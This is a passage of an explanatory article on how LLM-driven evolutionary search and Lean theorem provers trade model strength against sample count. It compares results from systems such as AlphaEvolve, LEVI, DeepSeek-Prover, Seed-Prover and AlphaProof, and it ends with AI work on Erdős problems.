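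Both statements could be true, because the two systems involve different kinds of work. FunSearch's short prompts gave a stronger model little extra information to use. AlphaEvolve's prompts contain much more, and a good answer may have to change several distant parts of a long file. Testing this explanation would require running the same models in both systems.

Georgiev and colleagues compared models of different strength within AlphaEvolve. On an easy problem, a model 15 to 30 times cheaper needed about twice as many calls as the stronger one, so its total cost was roughly a seventh to a fifteenth as much. On Nikodym sets, where a hint had already made a large difference, the cheaper model did not find the most elaborate constructions. The value of a stronger model can therefore depend on the problem, even when the rest of the system stays the same.

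### A small model that beat larger ones

Zhai and colleagues ran a more systematic test with their system X-evolve, using a problem from the theory of noisy communication. Thirteen symbols are arranged in a circle, and a receiver may confuse each symbol with its two neighbours. The aim is to find the largest set of five-symbol messages that the receiver can never mistake for one another. The largest known set has 9,633 messages. Zhai and colleagues counted how many model calls each search took to match that size, with three runs per model and a limit of 10,000 calls.

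| Model | Parameters | Calls in each run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion, 17 billion active per call | 1,287; 2,141; 1,037 | 1,488 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 72 billion | 736; 1,211; 4,199 | 2,049 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 32 billion | 1,132; 503; 2,507 | 1,381 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 8 billion | 2,077; 456; 3,680 | 2,071 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama | 8 billion | failed in all three | – |
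| Qwen2.5 Coder | 7 billion | 147; 1,061; 1,181 | 796 |

The smallest model had the best average, but three runs per model are too few to rank them. Two runs of the same model could differ by a factor of eight, while the averages of the five successful models differed by a factor of less than three. The runs do show that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on code was good enough, and that any advantage of the largest model was too small to distinguish from chance.

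The only model that failed was DeepSeek's, which often ignored instructions. It added comments when the prompt forbade them and failed to mark the adjustable parts of its programs, which X-evolve needs to search over settings. The failure had little to do with size, since another model with 8 billion parameters succeeded every time. Two of the three failed runs still reached 9,126 messages.

The experiment made the model's task easier because much of the search consisted of trying settings without calling the model, and because the prompt included a hint about which symbols in a message to compare. The target was a known record, and the count stopped once a model matched it, so the experiment didn't test whether a stronger model would have found a larger set.

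### Writing a first answer and improving one

In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model's zero-shot performance, meaning how well it does with no earlier candidates to build on, predicts the result of a search. They used the best of 12 samples as the zero-shot score. They then put 15 models through the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks: two route-planning problems, two bin-packing problems, two searches for an equation that fits data, and two searches for a better prompt. Each model had two 30-round runs per task from the same starting candidates. The whole study took about 72,000 model calls and cost around $500.

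Across all pairs of model and task, zero-shot performance explained only about 10% of the variation in final scores. The correlation was about 0.7 on one route-planning problem but close to zero on one equation problem.

The 10% figure understates how much model strength mattered. It concerns individual pairs, each based on two runs, so chance and the quirks of each task affect it heavily. Averaging over tasks removes much of that noise. In Zhang and colleagues' published averages, the correlation between zero-shot and post-search performance across the 15 models is about 0.88, so zero-shot performance accounts for nearly 80% of the variation. GPT-3.5 Turbo came last both before and after the search, and the models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters finished just above it. Someone choosing a model from the zero-shot averages alone could have avoided the worst ones.

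Those averages were much less useful for choosing among the better models. The top seven had zero-shot averages between 42.8 and 53.3 on a 100-point scale. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model had the lowest average of the seven but finished first after the search with 81.6. GPT-4o had the highest and finished second with 77.4. DeepSeek-V3 led after the first round of the search but finished fifth.

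Part of the reason is that a zero-shot test measures a different skill. In a zero-shot test, the model has to write a good solution from scratch, whereas in evolutionary search it mostly has to make a slightly better version of a solution in the prompt. Suppose two models have the same zero-shot score, but one improves on the candidate it is given once in 10 samples and the other once in 50. Over 300 samples, the first will make about 30 improvements and the second about six.

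Zhang and colleagues measured this second skill as the share of valid new candidates that beat the ones in their prompt. This share, zero-shot performance and edit size together explained 37% of the variation in final scores. Models that made larger edits tended to do worse, apparently because large edits were less likely to be improvements. The novelty of the candidates had almost no predictive value. On one route-planning problem, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model had about the same zero-shot score as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but its proposals kept jumping between very different routes, while Gemini's gradually settled around good ones.

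This evidence is somewhat circular, because Zhang and colleagues measured the improvement rate during the same runs whose results it was supposed to predict, and a run with frequent improvements will usually end well. Their stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which they paired models with similar zero-shot scores but different improvement rates, and let the weaker improver write a growing share of the candidates. Results fell steeply on route planning and bin packing, and less consistently on prompt writing. They acknowledge that swapping the model may change more than the improvement rate.

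The ranking of similarly strong models can also depend on how researchers test the finished program. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Driven Full-Component Evolution of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search*, evolved an algorithm that plans routes by repeatedly removing part of a route and rebuilding it. They divided the algorithm into seven components and evolved each for 300 generations, once with each of three models. The figures below show how much longer the resulting routes were than the best known routes on large problems not used in the search.

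| Limit on the finished algorithm | Hand-designed | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Grok-4.1-Fast | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 4.18% | 2.09% | 2.26% | 1.84% |
| 60 seconds | 10.38% | 4.71% | 2.72% | 2.68% |
| 10,000 steps | 3.25% | 1.21% | 1.29% | 1.03% |

DeepSeek's algorithm beat Grok's when both took the same number of steps but clearly lost when both had 60 seconds, evidently because each of its steps took longer. On smaller test problems, DeepSeek's algorithm came first under both step limits and Grok's came first under the time limit. All three evolved algorithms beat the hand-designed one in every comparison, even though Yu and colleagues had tuned its settings. They tested each finished algorithm ten times but appear to have run the evolution only once per model, so another run could easily change the ranking of the three.

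### Where small models get stuck

*LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) provides the most direct test of replacing strong models with cheap ones, using an evolutionary system built for that purpose. The system sends about 90% of its requests to cheaper models, which make small edits to existing programs. The rest go to Gemini 3 Flash, which is shown good programs of several kinds and asked to propose one of a different kind. The system also starts with a deliberately varied set of programs and keeps the best of each kind, so one successful approach can't crowd out the others.

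LEVI beat the best published results on six of seven computer systems problems, and most of the problems cost $4.50 each. The earlier systems used GPT-5 or Gemini 3.0 Pro and spent $15 to $30 per problem. But Tanveer took those results from other papers rather than rerunning the systems, so differences in set-up may explain some of the gap. One of LEVI's "smaller" models has 309 billion parameters, although it uses only 15 billion of them at a time.

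In a second experiment, every system used the same 30-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and was allowed 750 evaluations. On a problem about ordering database transactions so that they interfere less with each other, LEVI averaged 67.6 points over three runs, compared with 59.9 for OpenEvolve and 54.4 for GEPA, two other evolutionary systems. The software around a model can therefore affect results substantially.

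To find out what the stronger model contributed, Tanveer removed it and gave each version $0.50 per run, with three runs per version:

| Problem | With Gemini 3 Flash | Small model only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering database transactions | 64.7 | 67.4 |
| Running jobs on cheap computers that may be withdrawn | about 50–52 | about 50–52 |
| Spreading the parts of an AI model evenly across chips | 63.9 | 57.2 |

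On the transaction problem, the best programs all belonged to one family, and a small model could refine them well enough. Spending part of the budget on a stronger model reduced the number of refinements. On the second problem, the final scores were similar, but the version with the stronger model reached them sooner. The starting programs mattered far more than the strength of the model. In a separate test with the small model, starting without the varied set of programs lowered the score by almost eight points.

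On the third problem, by contrast, all three small-model runs stopped at the same score, and their best programs had the same structure. The full system found other kinds of program and passed 57.2 after spending about $0.10. The small model kept producing samples until it had spent $0.50, about five times as much, without improving its score. It might eventually have done so with a much larger budget.

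Mixing models does not by itself produce this benefit. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, choosing at random between Llama 4 Maverick and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model took 2,424 calls on average, more than either model needed alone. LEVI instead gives the stronger and weaker models different jobs.

### Simple sampling at $20 per problem

If the choice of model matters only sometimes, the elaborate search software may matter more. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* tests this on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. AlphaEvolve's code isn't public, so the researchers used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system, and compared it with two much simpler methods. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem.

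The first method, independent sampling, generated up to 2,000 programs from the same prompt and kept the best. The second generated programs in rounds of 20. After the first round, each new prompt included three programs picked at random from those that had run successfully. After ten rounds it started again from scratch. It never favoured programs with high scores, so it lacked the selection step that defines evolutionary search. It has three settings, compared with dozens in ShinkaEvolve.

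The second method beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems and tied it on two. Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two and tied it on two. Some differences were tiny. When the task was to pack 26 circles into a square and maximize the sum of their radii, ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598 and the second method reached 2.63590.

The simple methods' win over ShinkaEvolve on kissing numbers in 11 dimensions is also less impressive because all three methods did badly. Both simple methods found an arrangement of 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found one of 402, far below AlphaEvolve's 593. They fell short because the models tended to build an arrangement from scratch instead of extending a known one.

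The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 each time. Zhai and colleagues' results show that evolutionary runs vary a great deal, so a second run could have changed several of the nine outcomes. Both simple methods also sent every request to Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve divided its requests between Pro and two cheaper models from the same family. The equal dollar budget makes up for the difference in price, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the search method from the effect of using the strongest model throughout. It found that simple sampling with a good model was competitive with complex search using a weaker mix of models, which is a narrower finding than the paper's title suggests.

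Other parts of the study avoid some of these problems. With 50 programs per task, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming tasks that call for good approximate solutions. The second method beat AIDE, a specialised system, in six of ten machine learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, but independent sampling matched or beat AIDE in only two. Programs for these competitions almost never ran on the first try, so the researchers had to add a step in which the model repaired errors. The paper also cites later work on proof search, with budgets of hundreds of dollars, in which a very simple system again rivalled AlphaEvolve.

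When the evaluator is noisy, taking more samples can make the top score misleading. In another test, each method had to design a procedure for answering competition mathematics questions with a small model. The evaluator scored each design three times on 30 questions. With dozens of designs, the highest score was often due to luck. The selected designs scored more than ten percentage points lower on the following year's questions, while a hand-written majority-vote procedure dropped by about five and scored higher than they did. Testing the best 20% of designs more thoroughly before choosing one largely fixed the problem.

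Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, reached a similar conclusion about elaborate search software. Smith built a system that made a model repeatedly state a hypothesis, predict a score, write code, test it and explain the result. It produced a program for finding patterns in DNA that beat a standard tool and ran 11 times faster. Smith then compared ten versions of this loop with independent samples from the same model. Seven of the ten failed to beat independent sampling, and the full system scored lower than independent sampling while using seven to eight times as many tokens.

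One task and one model are too little evidence for Smith's inference that such systems only sample and recombine what training put into the model. Researchers have worked on finding DNA patterns for three decades, so the model probably learned good methods in training and had little to gain from step-by-step improvement. In the admissible set experiment, by contrast, Codey never completed the set without earlier programs to build on.

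### Changing the problem instead of the model

On one of the nine problems in the simple-sampling study, every method stopped at the same value, 0.3521. The problem concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a combination of waves. Each has a distance from zero beyond which it is never negative, and under certain conditions the two distances can't both be very small. The aim is to find how small their product can be, and every valid function gives an upper bound on the answer.

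AlphaEvolve's version of the problem, which came from earlier work by mathematicians, considered only functions of the form

$$f(x)=e^{-\pi x^2}\sum_{n=0}^{N}\alpha_n H_{4n}\!\left(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x\right),\qquad N=3,$$

where each H is a Hermite polynomial, one of a standard family, and the search chooses the coefficients α. The mathematicians had found a bound of 0.3523. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all lowered it to 0.3521, which is presumably about the best that four terms can do.

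The researchers then raised N to 7. Every function from the old version is still available, because the extra coefficients can be zero, so the best possible bound cannot get worse. They also rescaled the polynomials, because very large coefficients make the calculation unstable. With N = 7 the highest power is 28, and its coefficient in the usual form is 2^28, or about 268 million.

With this new version and the same $20, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. The change improved the bound by 0.0039, about 20 times as much as all the searching on the old version. People made the change, and none of the search systems could have, because the formula was part of the evaluator.

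Restricting the search space can also limit the results, however strong the model is. When the researchers limited the circles in the packing problem to a radius of 0.1, all three methods stopped at 2.514 instead of about 2.636, because good packings contain circles with a radius of about 0.13.

The wording of a prompt can also matter. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert advice, such as placing larger circles near the centre. It found its best packing in all three runs with that advice, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. Anyone comparing two systems with different prompts could mistake the effect of the advice for that of better software or a better model. The same advice made both simple methods slightly worse, perhaps because its author had written it to correct ShinkaEvolve's mistakes.

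### When more samples can replace a stronger model

Suppose a sample costs c, evaluating it costs e, and it produces the next needed improvement with probability p. The expected cost of that improvement is

$$\frac{c+e}{p}.$$

Suppose a strong model costs 2 cents per sample and succeeds once in 100 attempts, while a cheap one costs a tenth of a cent and succeeds once in 200. If evaluation is almost free, a success costs about $2 with the strong model and 20 cents with the cheap one. This case resembles Georgiev and colleagues' easy problem. If each evaluation costs $1, a success costs about $102 with the strong model and $200 with the cheap one. Cheap models therefore suit problems such as cap sets, where checking a candidate takes seconds. Tanveer also points out that they make less sense when an evaluation takes hours.

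A whole search needs many improvements, and the hardest one can account for most of the cost. In the earlier example, the solution needs ten improvements in sequence, and the strong model finds each one once in 100 samples, for 1,000 samples in total. If the cheap model is half as likely to find each one, it needs 2,000 samples but still costs less, because its price is a twentieth of the strong model's. But if it matches the strong model on nine of the improvements and finds the tenth only once in 100,000 samples, it needs about 100,900 samples, and the strong model is cheaper.

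In that second case, a mixture works better than either model alone. If every tenth request goes to the strong model, the first nine improvements take 900 samples and the last takes about 1,000 more. Only 190 of the roughly 1,900 samples come from the strong model. AlphaEvolve and LEVI divide the work in a similar way, and LEVI's results on spreading work across chips fit this pattern.

Nobody knows these probabilities in advance. When a search with a cheap model stalls, the next improvement may be too hard for that model, or the problem's formulation may allow nothing better. A short trial with a stronger model can help show which is the case. On the chip problem, separate runs that used a stronger model from the start soon matched the score at which the small model had stalled. On the Fourier problem, different methods had all stopped at 0.3521, and the bound improved only when people changed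 the formula.

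## Theorem provers that sample many proofs and check them in Lean

Evolutionary search works best when each small improvement raises the score. Proofs can't be scored this way, because an argument with one invalid step is not a proof. Theorem provers therefore rely on a stricter evaluator, the proof checker Lean, which either accepts a proof or rejects it. Their developers have found several ways to raise the chance of acceptance, including drawing more samples.

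### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing both theorems and their proofs. One example in *Lean-STaR* (2024) is the theorem that if n is at most m, then n + k is at most m + k. In the current version of Lean, a proof can look like this:

```
theorem add_both_sides (n m k : ℕ) (h₀ : n ≤ m) : n + k ≤ m + k := by
  induction k with
  | zero => exact h₀
  | succ k ih => exact Nat.succ_le_succ ih
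```

The first line states the theorem for natural numbers and gives the name h₀ to the assumption that n ≤ m. The second line starts a proof by induction on k, which leaves two cases to prove. When k is 0, the claim is h₀. In the second case, Lean lets the proof assume the claim for k, under the name ih, and the goal is the claim for k + 1. The last line uses a library theorem that adding 1 to both sides preserves an inequality.

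If the last line were `exact h₀`, Lean would reject the proof, because h₀ only proves n ≤ m and the goal is n + (k + 1) ≤ m + (k + 1). The goal follows from h₀, but the proof has to include the steps that derive it.

Tactics, which are commands such as `induction` and `exact`, build a proof term, a data structure that contains the whole argument from the axioms to the conclusion (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). A small central program, the kernel, then checks this term. A faulty tactic therefore can't prove a false theorem, because the kernel would reject the term it built.

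An invalid proof can still pass Lean's check through a kernel bug, which is very rare, or through cheating. For example, it can contain `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing part, or add a convenient axiom. The command `#print axioms` exposes both by listing everything a proof assumes. Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the intended problem, so mathematicians still have to confirm that, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted when OpenAI announced ten results with Lean certificates.

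The checker's reliability matters more as the number of samples grows. Some of the experiments below allow 8,192 attempts at each of 244 problems, or up to about two million proofs in total. A checker that wrongly accepted one bad proof in a million could inflate a model's score by one or two problems.

### Whole proofs and single steps

A step-by-step prover generates one tactic at a time, runs it in Lean and selects which resulting proof states to explore. A whole-proof prover writes the complete proof before Lean checks any of it.

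Checking each step may be less efficient than it sounds because Lean, unlike Botta and colleagues' ideal checker, can't determine whether a partial proof can still be completed. It only confirms that a step is legal and shows what remains to prove, and a long series of legal steps may never produce a finished proof.

By 2025, whole-proof provers were outperforming step-by-step provers. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) compares both kinds on miniF2F, a benchmark of school-level competition problems whose test set has 244 theorems. The best step-by-step system in the comparison, BFS-Prover, proved 70.8% with a budget of 2048 × 2 × 600, or about 2.5 million steps per theorem. DeepSeek's model of the same size, 7 billion parameters, proved 75.6% with 32 whole-proof attempts per theorem.

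The comparison is rough because a step is much shorter than a proof and the two models had different training. DeepSeek's model also reasoned in ordinary language before writing each proof. *Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance, argues that working line by line is often too fine-grained for high-level reasoning, and attributes the success of whole-proof models to their use of long reasoning.

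### Scores at different sample budgets

The table shows the share of miniF2F test problems each model proved within a given number of samples. The DeepSeek figures come from Ren and colleagues, and the Goedel figures come from *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | 1 sample | 32 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7 billion parameters | 58.6% | 75.6% | 79.9% | 82.0% |
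| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671 billion | 61.9% | 82.4% | 86.6% | 88.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8 billion | – | 84.6% | 87.9% | 90.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion | – | 88.1% | 91.8% | 92.2% |

The first few dozen samples help most. For the larger DeepSeek model, going from one sample to 32 added about 20 percentage points, while going from 32 to 8,192 added 6.5 points, or about 16 problems. The model averages about 6,750 tokens per attempt, so 8,192 attempts at one problem take around 55 million tokens.

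The single-sample scores greatly understate the difference between the two DeepSeek models. With one sample each, they are only 3.3 points apart, even though the larger model has 664 billion more parameters. Yet the larger model proved slightly more with 32 samples than the smaller one did with 8,192.

PutnamBench is harder. It contains about 650 problems, depending on the version, from the Putnam competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada.

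| System | Attempts per problem | Problems proved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671 billion | 32 | 22 of 658 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671 billion | 128 | 33 of 658 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671 billion | 1,024 | 49 of 658 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion | 32 | 43 of 644 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion, with repair | 32 | 57 of 644 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion, with repair | 184 | 86 of 644 |
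| Seed-Prover, light setting | 8–16, each revised up to 8–16 times | 201 of 657 |
| Seed-Prover, medium setting | the same, plus separate searches for difficult lemmas | 331 of 657 |

On this benchmark, the larger DeepSeek model more than doubled its score between 32 and 1,024 samples, because it rarely succeeded on many of the problems it could solve. It still left over 90% of the benchmark unsolved. Seed-Prover's light setting solved four times as many problems with at most a few hundred proofs per problem, so the number of samples can't explain the difference between the systems.

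A larger model doesn't always prove everything a smaller one can. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, running without written reasoning, solved 13 Putnam problems that the larger model had missed. Ren and colleagues traced this to the smaller model's frequent use of two library tools for counting finite sets, which never appeared in the larger model's proofs.

### Repairing a failed proof

When Lean rejects a proof, it reports where the error is and what remained to prove. Goedel-Prover-V2 can put this message and the failed proof back into the prompt and write a corrected version. Up to two rounds of repair raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on miniF2F from 88.1% to 90.4%, with 32 attempts per problem.

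How much of that gain comes from repair depends on whether one counts proofs or tokens. An attempt with two repairs can contain three proofs, so 32 attempts can contain 96. Without repair, the same model scored 89.8% with 64 samples and 90.5% with 128, so repair gained almost nothing when measured by number of proofs. But Lin and colleagues limited a repaired attempt to 40,000 tokens in total and an ordinary one to 30,000, so repair clearly helped when measured by tokens.

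The result is less ambiguous when the model is allowed up to five repairs and a larger token limit. In that setting, 32 attempts reached an average of 92.7%, compared with 92.2% for 8,192 attempts without repair. Counting every revision, the 32 attempts produced at most 192 proofs, about a fortieth as many. Performance fell significantly when the researchers withheld Lean's error messages but still let the model revise its proofs, so the gain came partly from the content of the messages and not just from the extra tries.

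Seed-Prover's light setting, which revises proofs, solved the second problem of the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) using about as much compute as sampling 64 to 256 separate proofs. Without revision, Seed-Prover needed a sampling budget of 8,192 proofs.

### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

A lemma is a smaller result that helps to prove a theorem. In one toy example, *Seed-Prover* proves 1 + 2 = 3 by first proving that 1 + 1 = 2 and that 1 + (1 + 1) = 3. Lean can check each lemma separately, so an attempt can earn some partial credit even if the whole proof fails. As in evolutionary search, keeping each success can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed.

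The hard part is choosing lemmas that are true, easier than the theorem and sufficient to prove it. Ren and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose model, to choose them and write an outline in Lean with `sorry` in place of each proof. A 7-billion-parameter prover then tried to fill each gap, using earlier lemmas as assumptions where needed. Over the course of training, this combination proved 90.2% of miniF2F's validation problems, nearly as many as the 671-billion-parameter prover.

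In its medium setting, Seed-Prover runs a separate search for each lemma it fails to prove, and the finished proofs can exceed 1,000 lines. Adding this setting raised its PutnamBench score from 201 to 331, though it also involved many more attempts.

In its heavy setting, the model first proposes about 5,000 conjectures about a problem that might serve as lemmas, such as that an unknown function never takes the same value twice, and tries to prove or disprove each. If every conjecture used the light setting's full budget, the model would generate between 320,000 and 1.3 million proofs. After days of computing, the system has several thousand proved facts and passes a few hundred of the most promising to the final search.

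One criterion for ranking lemmas is how often attempts to prove them succeeded. The ByteDance researchers found that lemmas with low success rates were often crucial to the final proof. A lemma the model can prove on every attempt probably adds little, because the model could prove it again inside the main proof.

At the 2025 IMO, Seed-Prover proved four of the six problems by the deadline and a fifth afterwards. The five include a geometry problem that a separate program solved in two seconds.

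### Training on accepted proofs

An accepted proof can also serve as a training example. In a method called expert iteration, the current model attempts problems that earlier versions failed to prove. Lean checks the attempts, developers train the next model on the proofs Lean accepts, and the cycle repeats. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2 both used this method.

The second stage of training is usually reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward. In each round, Ren and colleagues sampled 32 proofs for each of 256 problems and gave each proof a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise. The model learns nothing about a problem when all 32 attempts fail. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, 32 samples have a 3% chance of including a success, while 8,192 almost certainly include several. Sampling thousands of proofs can therefore find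 the first proofs of a hard problem, and training can then make such proofs common.

When problems are too hard for a prover to solve, training examples have to come from another source. Ren and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 outline proofs as a series of lemmas. For some problems, their small prover could not find a whole proof but could prove every lemma, and they joined the pieces into a few hundred complete proofs. Lin and colleagues turned the unproved parts of failed proofs into easier practice problems. Some of these statements were false, so they also added the negation of each one.

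Gains from one generation of models to the next are larger than most gains from sampling. *LEAN-GitHub* (2024) lists the first DeepSeek-Prover at 48.8% on miniF2F with 8,192 samples. Its successor reached 61.9% with one sample. The newer model was far larger, and researchers had corrected some of the benchmark's statements between the two results, which may have helped a little.

The 32-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2 scored 88.1% with 32 samples, close to the 88.9% that DeepSeek's model, 20 times larger, reached with 8,192. But Lin and colleagues' first training set consisted of proofs that the DeepSeek models had found in large-scale sampling, so part of Goedel-Prover-V2's apparent efficiency comes from that earlier search.

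This kind of training can also reduce variety. Late in training, Lin and colleagues saw single-attempt success rise while the score with 32 attempts fell. They countered this by averaging the parameters of the trained model, θ, with those of the model before training, θ₀:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta,\qquad 0<\alpha<1.$$

More of the original model lowered the single-attempt rate. The score with 32 attempts was highest at an intermediate mix.

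### AlphaProof and training on the target problem

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind used at the 2024 IMO, builds proofs one step at a time. Its 3-billion-parameter network takes the current state of a proof, suggests tactics, and estimates how many more steps the proof will need. A tree search tries these tactics in Lean, mostly exploring the branches that look most promising. When a tactic splits the goal into several parts, the search has to prove all of them, so AlphaProof scores the position by the part with the longest expected proof.

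Hubert and colleagues first trained AlphaProof's network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and then on 300,000 steps from human proofs. The main stage of training needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so a version of Gemini translated about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements. Some translations were wrong, but they were still useful for training, because AlphaProof tried both to prove and to disprove each statement and learned from each success that Lean confirmed.

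This training took about 80,000 TPU-days (TPUs are Google's AI chips) and greatly reduced the need for search. By the end, AlphaProof proved about 30% of past non-geometry IMO problems with only 300 search steps per problem, a rate that earlier versions could not match even with vastly more steps.

Increasing AlphaProof's search budget 360-fold, from two TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours per problem, raised its solve rate by over ten percentage points on both the IMO problems and a held-out part of PutnamBench. For problems that remained unsolved, AlphaProof used test-time reinforcement learning. It generated many variants of the target problem, such as special cases and generalisations, trained on them with the same method as before, and kept attempting the target as it improved.

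Resampling doesn't change a model's chance of proving a theorem, so if each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, a million attempts will almost certainly fail. Lean rejects every failed attempt in the same way, so the failures give the model nothing to learn from. An easier variant of the theorem may be provable, and training on its proof can make the model more likely to use a helpful technique when it next attempts the original. If this raises the chance of success to one in a thousand, a few thousand more attempts are enough.

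Test-time training raised the solve rate on both benchmarks by another 15 points over the 12-hour search, but it used on the order of hundreds of TPU-days per problem. At 300 TPU-days, that is 600 times as much compute as the search used. If search had kept improving at its earlier pace, that much compute would have added about 11 points without training. Search usually brings smaller gains as the budget grows, so training probably accounts for more than the remaining 4 points, but the published comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

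At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. After days of computing, AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together reached a silver-medal score.

### Quantum programs with proofs of correctness

By late 2026, the systems that produced Lean proofs resembled research groups more than repeated sampling. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, used teams of Gemini 4 agents to design programs for future quantum computers. An ordinary computer can test such programs only when they are small or use a restricted set of operations, so the rest need a proof instead.

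The researchers write a Lean specification that defines what a program must compute and how to calculate its cost, and leave the program and its proofs blank. The agents fill in the blanks. An independent verifier confirms that they have not altered the specification and have used only Lean's three standard axioms. For most of the tasks, the cost is the number of qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) multiplied by the number of T gates (operations that take many resources to protect from errors).

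| Task | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|
| Computing arcsin, an inverse trigonometric function | 290 times |
| Simulating how hydrogen fuel slows particles in nuclear fusion | 11.8 times |
| Simulating a light-driven chemical reaction | 8.2 times |
| Estimating energy levels in an enzyme that breaks down medicines | 2.5 times |

Formal proof contributed little to the largest reduction, which was for arcsin. The search began with a restricted type of circuit that an ordinary computer can check in seconds, and that stage cut the cost from over 108 million to 415,000, a factor of about 260. The agents then used operations that are hard to verify outside Lean, which cut the cost by another 11%, to 370,000. The three scientific simulations are better evidence for the method because their circuits are far too large to test.

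The agents built on earlier work through a shared wiki, which held the best verified program for each task, reusable lemmas and notes on dead ends. One proof that a shortcut could not work kept two other teams from pursuing it. Every four hours, the teams also met in an online forum to criticise each other's unproved ideas. Across the three simulations, the researchers attribute 61% of the improvement to ideas from within a team, 24% to the forum and 15% to material from other teams on the wiki. In the chemical reaction task, the team holding the record changed eight times.

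This makes a success rate hard to define. Shirobokov and colleagues plot their progress by iteration, up to about 180, but one iteration may involve several agents, many model calls and hours of work, so counting each iteration as one sample would badly understate the effort.

Machine-written proofs have become very long. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that agents in a Google DeepMind project wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal.

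### What is public about the 2026 conjectures

Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October 2026, with a version in Lean. The conjecture had been one of the main open questions in theoretical computer science. Its proof means that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation algorithms is NP-hard.

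A month later, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, also with a Lean certificate. The theorem limits how much faster quantum computers can be on problems without special structure. The startup's system used an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

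The Lean files contain only the proof that succeeded, so they don't show whether millions of failed proofs preceded each result, as they might in a Seed-Prover search. Three days of running could cover one long line of reasoning, a team of agents sharing partial results, or a very large number of independent attempts. For the Unique Games Conjecture, Aaronson's account doesn't include even the duration. Lean may also have been used only at the end, to certify an argument that the model had already worked out in ordinary mathematical language.

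Both proofs show what AI systems can now do, but neither is evidence about sampling. The benchmark results are much better evidence about sampling because the developers reported how many attempts they allowed.

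## Erdős problems: many proposed solutions and few that hold up

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems, often with a cash prize for a solution. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a public website. By August 2026 it listed 565 problems as solved and 652 as open, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Some of the problems are famous conjectures, and others are questions that nobody had looked at for decades.

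Most Erdős problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so a short program can't check an answer as it can check a cap set. Anyone with a chatbot can produce a proposed solution. Lean can settle whether the argument is valid, but somebody still has to decide whether it answers the question Erdős meant to ask and whether it is new.

### From 700 problems to four new results

In December 2025 a team led by Google DeepMind spent a week running Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems then marked open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what happened at each stage:

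| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 | 100% |
| Answers that passed the agent's own checker | 212 | 30% |
| Technically correct answers | 63 | 9% |
| Answers to the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| New results | 4 | 0.6% |

The checker judged arguments written in ordinary mathematical prose. The researchers preferred this to Lean partly because people have translated very little of the research literature into Lean, so a Lean proof can draw on few known results.

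A natural-language checker is much less reliable. The mathematicians on the team found fundamental flaws in 137 of the 212 answers that passed, or nearly two-thirds, and could not classify another 12. The team had too few experts to grade the 488 answers that the checker rejected, so some of those may have been correct.

The human graders weren't always consistent either. Five of them read Aletheia's first proof for problem 1051, which concerns when certain infinite sums are irrational. Four accepted it, but the fifth thought one step, justified only by "standard comparison theorems", was not rigorous enough. They argued about it but never agreed, and the paper uses a proof from a later run instead.

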